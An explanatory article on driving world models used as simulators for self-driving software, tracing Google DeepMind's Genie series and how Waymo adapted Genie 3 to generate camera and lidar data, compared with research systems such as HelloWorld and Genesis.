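# The Waymo World Model: how Genie 3 became a driving simulator, and how it compares with other driving world models

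## What is a driving world model, and what did it replace?

A driving world model is a machine-learning model that generates what a car's sensors would record as the car drives. It is a type of world model, which is any learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to actions. Given a picture of a street and a steering command, it generates the camera images that would follow, and sometimes also the lidar data, a cloud of 3D points that a sensor measures with laser pulses. Companies use these models as simulators to test and train self-driving software without putting a car on the road. In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, presented the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind.

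The software under test is the driving policy, which turns sensor input into a planned path or into steering and braking. Waymo calls its complete system of hardware and software the Waymo Driver. According to Waymo's *Behind the Innovation*, that system combines input from lidar, radar, cameras and external microphones to predict what other road users will do and plan its own path.

### Why road miles cannot test rare events

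Most driving is uneventful. The difficulty lies in the long tail of events that are each rare but together common enough to matter for safety. Such events, including near-misses and odd road layouts, are scarce in real fleet data, and the survey *World Models* (2026) gives this scarcity as a primary reason for building world models for driving.

A short calculation shows how scarce they are. Suppose that some event happens once in ten million miles on average. A fleet that drives ten million miles has only a 63% chance of meeting it. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, used a formula for failures that works equally well for encounters:

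n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here n is the number of miles, C is the desired confidence, and R is the chance that a single mile passes without the event. With C at 95% and R at 0.9999999, n is about 30 million miles. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would cover about 22 million miles a year. That fleet would need about 16 months to be 95% sure of at least one encounter. One encounter gives little evidence of how reliably a car copes. By the same report's method, estimating a failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures. At one failure per ten million miles, the imagined fleet would have to drive 960 million miles, which would take 44 years.

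Waymo (2026) has since reported that its fleet has driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles, enough to encounter a once-in-ten-million-miles event about twenty times. But each encounter happened once, on one street, with whichever version of the software was running that day. Engineers need a simulator to test a new version on the same event and on a hundred variations of it.

### One cut-in, four kinds of simulator

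Waymo has used real cars to stage a common hazard, in which a car in the next lane pulls ahead and swerves into the gap in front of the self-driving car, forcing it to brake hard. *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars*, a 2017 Atlantic article, describes one such test at 45 miles per hour on a closed course in California. On the first run, the self-driving car didn't have to brake nearly as hard as the engineers wanted, so the other driver cut in again and again from different angles. Each variation required another run with two fast-moving cars.

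**Replay of a recording** is the simplest substitute. Suppose a car recorded another driver cutting in last year. Engineers feed the stored images and lidar points to the new software and note what it would do. Everything in the recording is real, including the glare and the other driver's timing. But if the new software brakes half a second earlier, the next recorded frame still shows the road from where the old car was, and the other driver carries on as before. Replaying recorded data that does not respond to the driving policy's actions is called open-loop simulation. In closed-loop simulation, the policy's actions change what happens next and what it then sees.

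Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same policies differently, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Open-loop testing scores a policy only in situations that an expert's driving led to, while closed-loop testing scores it in situations that its own driving led to. A policy that edges towards the kerb never has to recover in a replay, because the next frame puts it back in its lane. Replay can also penalise good driving. The usual measure is distance from the recorded path, so if the human in the recording braked for the cut-in, a safe lane change counts as an error. Some policies score well in replay by relying on the car's own speed and heading and making little use of the cameras.

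Some simulators make recorded traffic partly reactive. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes a traffic simulator from Waymo's researchers in which simulated cars can follow their recorded paths but adjust their speed to avoid whatever is directly in front. If the self-driving car brakes, the car behind it brakes too, but a car that cuts in still follows exactly the path it took in the recording.

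**A hand-built 3D engine** closes the loop completely. CARLA, an open simulator from 2017 that researchers still use widely, works like a video game, in which people model the streets and vehicles and program the physics. An engineer can change the cut-in by editing the numbers for its gap, speed and angle. The engine also holds the exact position of every object, so engineers can be certain whether two cars touched. Its weaknesses are appearance and behaviour. Somebody has to build each street, and the result looks drawn compared with the real camera images the policy learned from. The car that cuts in follows a script or a simple rule, and Fu and colleagues regard realistic behaviour by other road users as the harder of the two problems. Both weaknesses widen the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between how a driving policy behaves in simulation and on the road.

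**Reconstruction** again starts from the recording, but rebuilds the scene in 3D and renders it from new viewpoints. The leading technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a large set of soft-edged blobs, each with a position, shape and colour. A computer adjusts the blobs until the rendered images match the recorded ones, so the simulated street looks like the real one. If the software separates the other car from the background, engineers can also move that car to create a cut-in that never happened.

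Splatting reconstructs well only what the cameras saw. If a car stayed in the next lane during the recording, the cameras saw only some of its sides, and the others look smeared or torn when a simulation makes it swerve across. In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects testing. They took nine recorded Waymo scenes, removed all moving traffic except one vehicle, and made that vehicle cut in, approach head-on or stand still facing the self-driving car. They tried each behavior at two settings of distance and speed, which gave 54 runs of 16 seconds. The same camera-based policy drove in every run, with the same rule for detecting a collision. It avoided a collision in 12 of the 54 runs (22%) when the other vehicle was the splatting reconstruction, and in 34 (63%) when it was a complete vehicle that a model had generated from a single image.

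An off-the-shelf image-to-3D model reached 33 runs on the same backgrounds, so most of the gain came from showing a complete car and very little from the paper's own refinements. Nobody ran these manoeuvres on a road, so the higher figure may be no more accurate than the lower one. The experiment does show that a tester can easily mistake a fault in the image for a fault in the driving policy. Other researchers work around the same weakness by combining methods. *CARLA-GS* (2026) uses CARLA to work out a physically feasible path for a vehicle, renders the result with splats, and substitutes generated 3D models for nearby vehicles that would otherwise tear.

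**A generative model** doesn't need a stored 3D scene. It generates images of the cut-in from what it has learned about how streets and vehicles look in motion. It can fill in the side of a car that no camera recorded because its training data contained many other cars. Waymo cites this as its model's advantage over splatting when the simulated route is far from the recorded one. The same model can also cover the street in snow or add an elephant.

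A driving world model's output is plausible but not necessarily correct. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 200 papers in *From Generation to Simulation* and describe today's world models as samplers. They draw a likely continuation from patterns in the training data, whereas a physics engine calculates the motion. This causes their typical faults, in which objects appear or vanish without cause, geometry shifts over long runs, and the same action has different visible consequences at different times. In a generated cut-in, the other car might stop in a shorter distance than any tyres would allow. The output is also harder to check, because only six of the 163 implemented systems that Wang and colleagues examined let a user query the state of objects or physical parameters while the model runs. With the rest, a tester has to estimate measurements such as the gap between two bumpers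 from the output.

### How a video model generates a drive

Many current video models use diffusion. During training, a computer adds random noise to real footage, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To generate video, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a picture is left.

By itself, this would generate an arbitrary street. To get the street they want, developers use conditioning, which means giving the network extra inputs that its output should follow, both in training and afterwards. In *3D and 4D World Modeling*, Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort these inputs into three groups: geometric inputs, such as camera positions, maps and boxes around vehicles; action inputs, such as steering or a planned path; and semantic inputs, such as a text prompt or a weather label. In driving, developers often supply a scene layout, a structured description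 of lanes, traffic lights and the positions of road users. For the cut-in, the layout would move the other car's box across the lane line, the action input would set how hard the self-driving car brakes, and a prompt could ask for rain at dusk.

A diffusion model can generate a whole clip at once, but then the car's actions have to be fixed in advance. Closed-loop simulation requires the model to generate video step by step. The model produces a frame or a short block of frames, the driving policy responds by steering or braking, and the model generates the next block from that action and the recent frames. One continuous stretch of simulated time generated this way is called a rollout.

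A model trained to continue real footage must continue its own output during a rollout, so errors can build up. If one frame shows a lane line slightly bent, the model generates the next frame from the bent line and has no other record of the road to correct it against. A 16-second rollout at ten frames a second has 160 frames, so an error of one centimetre per frame, always to the same side, would move a car 1.6 metres, nearly half a lane. Random errors partly cancel out, but as the frames come to look less like anything in the training data, further errors become more likely. This gradual loss of quality or consistency is called drift. Waymo writes that longer simulations are harder to compute and to keep stable.

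Post-training and distillation also affect a model's cost. A developer can train a model from scratch on its own road recordings, or post-train a general video model, which means training it further for a particular use. Because removing noise over many steps is slow, developers use distillation, in which they train a smaller or faster model to reproduce the output of a larger or slower one.

### Waymo's earlier simulators

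Waymo went through most of these stages. Its first well-known simulator, Carcraft, began as a way to play back recorded drives. *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars* reported that by 2017, 25,000 virtual cars were driving a total of eight million miles a day in Carcraft. Engineers could turn one four-way stop into 800 scenarios by varying the cars' arrival times and speeds, a practice they called fuzzing. Most of these runs skipped object recognition. Carcraft gave the software the information that a pedestrian was there, so the runs tested the car's decisions but not its perception.

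SimulationCity, described in Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021), created whole synthetic trips, such as a 20-minute ride across San Francisco, with simulated lidar and raindrops on the sensors. It based the behaviour of other drivers on real-world statistics, so a tailgater would usually brake in time but occasionally would not. Waymax, which Waymo's researchers introduced in 2023, simulates only the movements of road users, not sensor data. *SceneDiffuser++* (2025), from Waymo and the University of Texas at Austin, replaced more of the hand-written parts with learned ones. It is a generative world model of traffic across a city, in which a single trained model adds, removes and moves road users and changes the traffic lights. The Waymo World Model of 2026 generates the camera images and lidar.

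### Three things called a "world model"

People in the field use the term for at least three things. The first is the simulator described so far, which runs in a data centre and stands in for the road.

A second is a predictor inside the car. When another vehicle cuts in, the predictor estimates what would happen if the car braked or changed lanes, and the car takes the better option. WoTE, a research system that Guan and colleagues discuss, predicts the scene as a map seen from above and scores each candidate path against it, so it doesn't need realistic pictures.

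The term also covers networks used as the backbone of a driving policy. Such a network first learns about traffic by predicting how scenes unfold, and developers then train all or part of it to output a path. The finished policy may never generate a frame. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) similarly divides the driving literature into simulators, state spaces for planning, and prediction as a training signal.

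The same architecture can fill more than one of these roles. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) distinguishes by function between a world model used to train one particular policy and one used as reusable simulation infrastructure. Kong and colleagues define "world model" more strictly, excluding generators that produce images without predicting how a scene responds to actions.

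Evidence that a model works well in one role doesn't show that it will work well in another. Guan and colleagues point out that a model with realistic video may plan badly, and that a model which improves planning may be a poor simulator. The roles also differ in the speed and detail they require. A simulator that takes a minute to generate each second of driving is still useful for overnight tests, but a car at 45 miles per hour travels 20 metres for every second its predictor spends computing. A predictor can leave out the low sun behind the car ahead, but a simulator needs to include it because the glare might keep the cameras from detecting the cut-in.

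## What was Genie 3 before Waymo used it?

Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, announced Genie 3 in August 2025. A user describes a place in words, and the model generates it frame by frame as the user moves around in it. Genie 3 was the third model in a series that began in early 2024 with side-scrolling video games. DeepMind designed it mainly to give AI agents (programs that perceive and act) somewhere to practise, not for cars.

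In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, one of Genie's developers credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularizing the term "world model". World models have usually learned from recordings that pair each image with an action. Such recordings are scarce, but the internet has an enormous amount of video without recorded actions, and DeepMind built the first Genie to learn from it.

### Genie 1: learning the controls by watching

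In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) describe a model that learned from videos of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps across a landscape seen from the side. They collected 55 million 16-second clips of public internet video and kept the best 6.8 million, about 30,000 hours. The clips showed what happened on the screen but not which buttons the player pressed. Three networks together turned this footage into something playable.

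The video tokenizer compresses each frame of 160 by 90 pixels into about 900 whole numbers, called tokens. It divides the frame into patches of 4 by 4 pixels and replaces each patch with one of 1,024 possible tokens. A decoder turns the tokens back into pixels. Each token also carries some information about earlier frames, which helps with movement.

The latent action model supplies the missing button presses by inferring each action from its effect ("latent" means hidden). Its encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and outputs one of eight codes. Its decoder receives the frames so far and that code, and predicts the next frame. If the character is standing at the edge of a gap, the earlier frames are enough to predict the background and the colour of the character's hat, but not whether the player is about to jump. A choice among eight codes carries only three bits of information,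 far too little to describe a whole picture. The code therefore reduces the decoder's error most when it marks the change that the earlier frames don't predict, which in a platform game is usually the player's move.

This procedure doesn't tie codes to particular buttons, so a new user has to try all eight, as with an unfamiliar controller. But Bruce and colleagues found that each code had the same effect from one picture to the next. After training, they discarded the latent action model's encoder and decoder and kept only the table of eight codes.

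The dynamics model generates the game by predicting the tokens of the next frame from the tokens of past frames and a latent action. During training, the researchers hid at least half of the tokens at random, and the network learned to fill them in. To play, a user supplies a starting picture, which can be a photograph or a child's sketch, and picks a latent action by number, from 0 to 7. The dynamics model fills in the next frame over 25 passes, the tokenizer's decoder turns the result into pixels, and the user picks another number.

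All three networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models, modified to reduce the computation that video requires. A standard transformer compares every token with every other. Sixteen frames hold about 14,400 tokens, which would mean some 207 million comparisons in each layer. Genie instead compares each token with the others in its frame, then with those at the same position in other frames. This takes about 13 million comparisons. Most of them are within frames, and their number grows in proportion to the number of frames instead of its square.

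To check that the codes really controlled the video, Bruce and colleagues generated versions of real clips, first with the actions that the latent action model had inferred and then with random ones. They compared the fourth frame of each version with the real one:

Δ = PSNR(x, x̂) − PSNR(x, x̂′)

Here x is the real frame, x̂ is the frame generated from the inferred actions, and x̂′ is the frame generated from random actions. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, rises as two images become more alike. A version with 2.5 billion parameters scored 1.91 decibels, so the squared pixel error was about 55% larger with random actions than with inferred ones. When the latent action model worked from compressed tokens instead of the original pixels, the score fell to 1.33, probably because compression had removed some of the movement.

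An imitation test gave better evidence that the codes meant something. The researchers used the latent action model to label the actions in videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a platform game almost certainly absent from the model's training data. They then trained a policy to predict the expert's next latent action. With as few as 200 labelled examples to translate the codes into real button presses, the policy solved as many levels as one trained on the expert's true actions. A separate model, trained on videos of robot arms without any action data, also learned codes for moving the arm down, up and left.

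A self-driving company has less need for latent actions because its cars record their own steering and braking. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024), an independent reimplementation of Genie, includes a version that takes known actions directly and so avoids any error in inferring them. Ordinary dashcam video has no record of steering or braking. With such video, a single latent action code might also mix the camera car's moves with those of other drivers, which are just as hard to predict. Platform games mostly avoid this problem.

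The finished Genie 1 had about 11 billion parameters and ran at roughly one frame per second. Its memory covered 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video at the ten frames per second of its training clips. In a street scene, if a cyclist passed behind a parked van for three seconds, the model would have had no record of the cyclist by the time they should have reappeared.

### Genie 2: three dimensions, but not quite real time

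DeepMind moved the series into 3D ten months later. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) presented a model that turns a single picture into a world that a person can explore with a keyboard and mouse. The model could draw a place again after the user had looked away and back. It could also start from the same frame several times and generate different outcomes for different actions, which a tester needs to work out what would have happened if a car had braked earlier.

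Genie 2 generates its frames by diffusion instead of filling in tokens. An autoencoder compresses each frame, a transformer generates the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the user's action, and a decoder turns that into a picture. To make the controls more responsive, the developers used classifier-free guidance, in which the model makes one prediction with the action and one without it, then exaggerates the difference.

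Genie 3's worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, though most of the published examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* gave the resolution as 360p and reported that errors often appeared well before a minute had passed. Parker-Holder and colleagues published some of these errors. In one clip a ghost appears in a garden without any action by the player, and in another a snowboarder starts doing parkour. The published clips came from the full model, but playing in real time required a distilled version with lower picture quality.

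DeepMind also disclosed much less than it had about Genie 1. *Game Worlds on Tap* noted that the developers did not reveal how they built the model or improved on their earlier work. They gave no parameter count and did not explain how the network learned what each key does.

### What DeepMind disclosed about Genie 3

Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced Genie 3 on 5 August 2025. It generates 720p video at 24 frames per second and responds to the user in real time, so it has about 42 milliseconds per frame to take account of the user's latest action and everything relevant that has already appeared. Its visual memory reaches back up to one minute, or 1,440 frames, compared with 16 frames for Genie 1. In one example, the camera moves around a Greek temple for 40 seconds, and the trees to the left of the building look the same each time they come back into view.

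Genie 3 generates each frame from the description, the earlier frames and the user's actions, without an explicit 3D representation of the temple. Gaussian splatting does use such a representation, and a building stays in place because the blobs that form it have fixed positions. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call Genie 3's consistency an emergent capability, meaning that it arose from training without anyone building it in. They argue that generating worlds frame by frame makes them more dynamic than a reconstruction.

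Genie 3 also accepts text while it is running, so a user can change the weather or add a character by typing. DeepMind calls these inputs promptable world events and suggests using them to expose agents to unexpected situations. A user could then create many different hazards from a single generated street scene.

DeepMind has not published a technical paper on Genie 3. It also has not disclosed the network's size, its training data, the hardware it needs or how its memory works, so outsiders can judge the model only by its output. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025) compares the model's frame-by-frame generation with the way a language model produces text. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, a later page about the model, gives a slightly lower speed of 20 to 24 frames per second.

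Parker-Holder and Fruchter did list five limits:

- An agent can perform only a narrow range of actions itself. Text can bring about many other changes, but these do not count as the agent's own actions.
- Complex interactions between several independent agents are hard to model accurately.
- The model cannot reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy.
- Writing is often legible only if the prompt contains the words.
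- A session can last a few minutes, not hours.

The narrow range of actions matters least for driving, since a car mainly needs to steer, accelerate and brake. The other four limitations are serious. At a busy junction, many independent agents respond to one another. An engineer who wants to test a particular junction in San Francisco needs its lanes in the right places, and garbled lettering on road signs could confuse a driving policy that reads them. The behaviour of other people may take longest to solve. heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, based on a 2026 interview with Google's world-model researchers, describes understanding people in unpredictable situations as a challenge still to come. The researchers compared the state of world models with that of language models in 2021.

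### Agents, subscribers and share prices

DeepMind's stated aim for Genie 3 was to train agents. In *Genie 3*, a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Ball and Spencer presented world models as a step towards artificial general intelligence, because agents could practise in an unlimited supply of simulated environments. Parker-Holder and Fruchter said that agents such as robots and autonomous systems might be trained or tested in these worlds. Six months before Waymo announced its driving simulator, TechTalks wrote that it was unclear whether such expensive models would have valuable uses right away.

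The first agent to try Genie 3 was DeepMind's SIMA, which was built to follow plain-language instructions in 3D virtual worlds. In Genie 2, SIMA had already opened a red or a blue door on request. The researchers now generated several worlds with Genie 3 and gave SIMA goals to reach in each. SIMA sent movement commands to Genie 3, which generated the result of each command without being given the goal. A driving simulator needs the same separation, because a test would be worthless if the simulated road changed to suit the car's plan.

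Parker-Holder and Fruchter reported no success rates and described the test as a check that Genie 3's worlds were compatible with future training. The test showed that an agent could pursue goals in a generated world, but it did not address whether practice there would make an agent better anywhere else.

At first only a small group of academics and creators could use Genie 3. On 29 January 2026, *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced a web app for adult subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan in the United States. Users could describe or upload a scene, adjust a preview image, choose a first-person or third-person view, then walk, fly or drive through the result. The app limited each generation to 60 seconds and left out promptable events. Rivas and colleagues warned that the worlds did not always follow the prompt or real physics, and that characters sometimes responded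 late or poorly to the controls.

The release still alarmed investors. Barrientos reported in *How Google's Project Genie Just Turned a Single Sentence Into a Playable 3D World* that shares in Unity, which makes a widely used game engine, and Take-Two, the publisher of Grand Theft Auto, fell on fears that the technology would disrupt the games industry. The app was little competition for either company, because it offered one minute of exploration on a plan that cost $250 a month, while a game engine can keep score, save a player's progress and bring back exactly the same room a week later. Investors were presumably reacting to what later versions might do.

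### Genie 4 and the question of duration

Google previewed Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, eight months after Waymo presented its own model based on Genie 3. Genie 4 is Google's first real-time world model to generate its own sound, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like real life* (Gangwar, 2026). Users can also edit a scene in plain language as it runs. *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes DeepMind's Raia Hadsell, Diego Rivas and Hang Qi, who say the most dramatic improvement is in how it simulates people.

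Genie 4 relies on other Google models. Gemini Omni, a video generator, helps keep appearance and movement realistic. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a reasoning model, divides a requested event into steps, checks the incoming frames to see whether each step has happened, and changes the plan if the user intervenes. In an early robotics experiment, a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes the plan. In Deutscher's example, a robot arm solders two car parts together, and Argon can turn that task into dozens of detailed prompts for Genie 4. Developers could then use the footage to train robots.

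Reports on how long these worlds last appear to conflict. Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote in 2025 that Genie 3 stayed consistent for a few minutes, but gen-ai.news' *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) reported that Genie 4 had doubled the maximum length from one minute to about two. The one-minute figure most likely refers to the limit in Project Genie, which cut off every session at 60 seconds regardless of how long the model could have continued. Genie 3's visual memory also reaches back one minute, but a world can remain coherent for three minutes even if the model can no longer draw on the first two.

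The two-minute figure for Genie 4 conflicts with Google DeepMind's own page about the model, *Genie 4*, which gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction. Early testers may have had longer sessions than the public release allows, but DeepMind has not explained the difference. By the company's own figures, Genie 4 supports shorter sessions than Genie 3 did. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels three-quarters of a mile in a minute, which is enough to simulate another car cutting in but far too little for a trip across a city.

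Three of Genie 3's limits reappear almost unchanged on the Genie 4 page: interactions between several agents, the accuracy of real places, and legible text. DeepMind has also added drift, meaning that visual details can shift and objects may not persist as they should. Drift is more noticeable in longer runs, after several complex edits, or as the user moves through the scene. A simulated drive involves constant movement, and a tester who adds rain and then a stalled lorry is making this kind of edit. DeepMind earlier said Genie 3 could sustain interaction without degrading. It has given no measurement of drift for either model, so the new warning may reflect greater candour, more demanding scenes or a real loss of stability.

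## How did Waymo turn Genie 3 into a driving simulator?

Waymo announced the Waymo World Model on its blog on 6 February 2026, eight days after Google opened Genie 3 to subscribers. The company said the work would help it expand to more markets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). The blog post remains the main public source on the model, and Waymo's researchers cited it when they referred to the model in a paper three months later. The post consists of short videos and descriptions, without measurements.

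Genie 3 as DeepMind released it could not have been used to test a self-driving car. It generates a single view, which the user steers with keys and text. A driving simulator has to generate lidar data and views from several cameras fixed at different angles, all showing the same street at the same moment. It also has to let testers specify in metres where the car drives and where other vehicles are. *HelloWorld* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) compared eight world models and found no public report of Genie 3 generating several views at once or following a scene layout.

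Waymo adapted Genie 3 to driving by post-training it. Waymo says it started from a general model because most driving simulators learn only from one company's road recordings. Genie 3 had already learned from a huge and varied collection of videos, so the adapted model can generate things that no Waymo car has recorded. Road recordings are monotonous. In the fleet data that Lu and colleagues collected for their own model, 83% of the clips were labeled "straight road" and under 4% showed rain.

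The post's acknowledgements suggest that Waymo did most of the work. They credit 18 people with the main research, engineering and evaluation, then thank 22 people at DeepMind for discussions and insights. Those 22 include Jack Parker-Holder and Shlomi Fruchter, who had announced Genie 3. Waymo doesn't say which company ran the training or whether DeepMind gave it a copy of Genie 3.

### What the videos show

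Fourteen of the videos show unusual scenes, including a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a lorry facing the wrong way and blocking the road, an elephant, a lion and a pedestrian in a T-rex costume. For two scenes, one with an elephant and one of an ordinary city street, readers can also rotate the generated point cloud to see it from any side.

The clips show that the model can produce such scenes, but not how reliably, because Waymo chose them and hasn't said how many attempts it discarded. Viewers can judge whether the elephant looks realistic, but they can't check whether the lidar points on its flank are at the right distance, because there is no real recording of the scene to compare with.

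Another video comes closer to an actual test. It first follows a real event in which a vehicle drives the wrong way, then switches to generated camera and lidar data as the Waymo Driver takes evasive action. This was presumably a closed-loop run, but Waymo doesn't show how the real encounter continued, so viewers can't compare the two.

### How a video model can generate lidar

Waymo writes only that its post-training transfers Genie 3's knowledge from 2D video into 3D lidar output. Published research gives a better idea of how this can work.

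A lidar sensor fires laser pulses and times their reflections. Because it measures in a regular pattern, engineers can store the data as a grid, known as a range image, as well as display it as a cloud of points, which looks nothing like video. Each row of the grid stands for an angle up or down (elevation), each column for a direction around the car (azimuth), and each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. *CrossLiDAR* (2026) reports that the grid for the top lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recordings for researchers, has 64 rows and 2,650 columns. The columns cover the full circle, so they are about 0.14° apart.

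A pixel's position in the grid gives its two angles, and three formulas convert it to a point:

x = r cos φ cos θ

y = r cos φ sin θ

z = r sin φ

Here r is the distance, φ is the elevation and θ is the azimuth. The sensor is at the origin, with x pointing forward, y to the left and z up. For example, a pixel with a distance of 20 metres, an azimuth of 30° and an elevation of −2° gives a point 17.3 metres ahead of the sensor, 10.0 metres to its left and 0.7 metres below it. If the sensor is two metres above the road, the laser has hit something 1.3 metres off the ground, perhaps the door of a parked van.

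A series of range images is therefore a kind of video, so a network that generates video can learn to produce it. What the network has learned about shapes still helps, because the outline of a van in a range image resembles its outline in a photograph.

A slightly blurred edge is a minor fault in a photograph, but it can create false points when the pixels store distances. Suppose the van is 20 metres away and the wall behind it is 40 metres away. If the network blurs the edge between them, a pixel may get the average distance of 30 metres. The formulas turn this into a point 26 metres ahead and 15 metres to the left, in the empty space between the van and the wall. Enough such points could look like an obstacle to a driving policy.

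Some pulses never return, for example because they went into the sky. A range image must mark their pixels as empty, since any distance value would create a surface that isn't there.

### HelloWorld: camera images first, then lidar

HelloWorld, a driving world model with two billion parameters, broadly resembles Waymo's project, and its developers have described it in far more detail. It generates video for seven cameras and then matching lidar data. Lu and colleagues adapted it in three stages from Cosmos-Predict2.5, a general video model from NVIDIA.

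The network first trained on 3.7 million short video clips. About 35% came from a fleet of cars with seven cameras each, and the rest from sources such as walking tours, indoor scans and computer games. The network treated each camera's footage as a separate video and learned how the picture changes when the camera moves. Ordinary video doesn't show whether the camera moved one metre or ten, so a marker on each clip indicates whether its camera motion is given in real metres.

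In the second stage, the researchers connected neighbouring cameras so that a car leaving one picture would enter the next. The new connections initially contributed nothing to the output, so the network could learn to use them gradually without losing what it had already learned. The third stage added scene layouts. The researchers drew the lanes and the boxes around vehicles as they would appear from each camera, and a side network fed these drawings into the main one.

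A separate diffusion network generates the lidar. It keeps the video from all seven cameras fixed and removes noise from a series of range images until they match the video. The researchers reused a video autoencoder to compress the range images, filling two of its three colour channels with the distance and the third with whether the pulse returned. During training, they penalised points in the empty space between two surfaces, which discourages false points such as those between a van and the wall behind it.

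Lu and colleagues tested the network by giving it real camera footage from 100 recorded clips and comparing the lidar it generated with the real lidar. The distances were off by 2.3 metres on average. Compressing and decompressing real lidar with a slightly different autoencoder caused an average error of only 0.4 metres, so most of the 2.3 metres probably came from estimating distances from pictures. Within the area where the researchers could compare HelloWorld with an NVIDIA generator adapted to the same fleet, HelloWorld was off by 2.2 metres and the NVIDIA generator by 6.2. But the NVIDIA generator had three cameras instead of seven and generated each frame separately.

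These averages include only pixels where both the generated and the real lidar recorded a return, so the error would not increase if the generated lidar missed a pedestrian completely.

The lidar was also unsteady from frame to frame. After correcting for the car's own motion, the researchers found that about 67% of points agreed in distance with the next frame to within half a metre. Moving traffic explains some of the disagreement, but adding a network that shifts points along their rays raised the figure to 83%. This network uses neighbouring frames and works only after the run has finished, so it can't help a driving policy that needs the next lidar frame before it can act.

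When the camera footage is generated, as with Waymo's elephant, there is no real lidar to compare with. The researchers caution that success with real footage doesn't establish the same quality for generated footage.

### Genesis and Waymo's own research

*Genesis* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the carmaker Xiaomi, generates lidar without a range image. The model sorts lidar points into a grid seen from above. An autoencoder compresses this grid, and a diffusion network generates new ones. To obtain points, the decoder sends virtual rays from the sensor and calculates where each would hit something. A filter then deletes points in cells that are probably empty.

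The video half of Genesis started from a pre-trained driving model, but the researchers trained the lidar half from scratch. The lidar half can benefit from that earlier training only through the generated images, which the model projects onto the grid. Both halves also receive the same scene layout and text description.

Guo and colleagues measured accuracy by Chamfer distance, the average gap between each generated point and the nearest real point, and between each real point and the nearest generated one. With real images as input, the distance was 0.611 one second into a clip and 0.633 after three seconds. With generated images, it rose only to 0.634 and 0.641, which the researchers regard as a sign of robustness.

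Another of their experiments suggests a less flattering explanation, that the lidar half makes little use of the images, so it hardly matters whether they are real. In versions that had no first frame to start from, adding the images made the one-second result slightly worse, at 0.668 instead of 0.661. If so, the cameras and lidar would agree mainly on what the layout and the description specify, and could disagree about an elephant that appears only in the pictures.

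Waymo's researchers have published a method that generates camera and lidar data together. *Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns dashcam video into the data a Waymo car would have recorded, with eight camera views and a range image for the top lidar. Two diffusion networks, one for each type of sensor, remove noise in parallel and repeatedly exchange information, which helps objects appear in the same place in the camera views and the range image. The range image records four values per pixel: distance, the strength of the reflection, how far the pulse was stretched, and whether it returned. Adding lidar slightly reduced the quality of the camera images.

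The Waymo World Model may work like Sensor2Sensor, since Waymo's post acknowledges 11 of that paper's 15 authors. But Sensor2Sensor has only about 250 million parameters and builds on an image model called CAT3D, and the paper doesn't mention using Genie 3. Waymo's method could resemble any of these three systems or differ from all of them.

### Control by driving, layout and language

Waymo lists three ways to control its simulator. The first, driving action control, makes the generated world respond to specific driving inputs. Engineers can use it to ask whether the Waymo Driver could safely have gone ahead in a situation where it gave way.

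Waymo has not published how closely the generated video follows those inputs, but Lu and colleagues have measured this for HelloWorld. Their model receives the car's path as a set of rays. For each pixel, it gets the direction d in which the camera is looking and the moment m = o × d, where o is the camera's position. These values change as the car moves and turns, so every pixel carries information about the motion. The researchers estimated the camera's path from the generated video and compared it with the requested path. In ten-second clips with seven cameras, the typical error was 4.9 metres, more than the width of a lane. A distilled version of the model reduced it to 1.9 metres. Some of this error could come from the car moving at the wrong speed, which would put it too far forward or back rather than in the wrong lane. Estimating the path from video also adds error.

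Following the path exactly can also be a fault. In one demonstration, Lu and colleagues sent the car through a road barrier into the opposite lane, and the model generated a coherent view from the other side, though a real car would have crashed. HelloWorld doesn't model the vehicle's mechanics. It generates what the sensors would record along a given path, so another program has to detect the collision. Waymo doesn't explain in its post what happens when a simulated car touches something, or whether the driving inputs are pedal and steering commands or a finished path.

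The second control is the scene layout. Engineers can change the road, set the traffic lights, and decide where other road users are and how they behave. Waymo shows generated scenes that follow such layouts but doesn't report how often vehicles appear in their specified positions.

This control also affects what the first one can be used to prove. Whether the Waymo could have gone ahead safely depends on whether the other driver would have braked, and the recording doesn't show that because the Waymo gave way. Someone has to write the other driver's reaction into the layout, or a model has to predict it. Waymo does not say which it uses.

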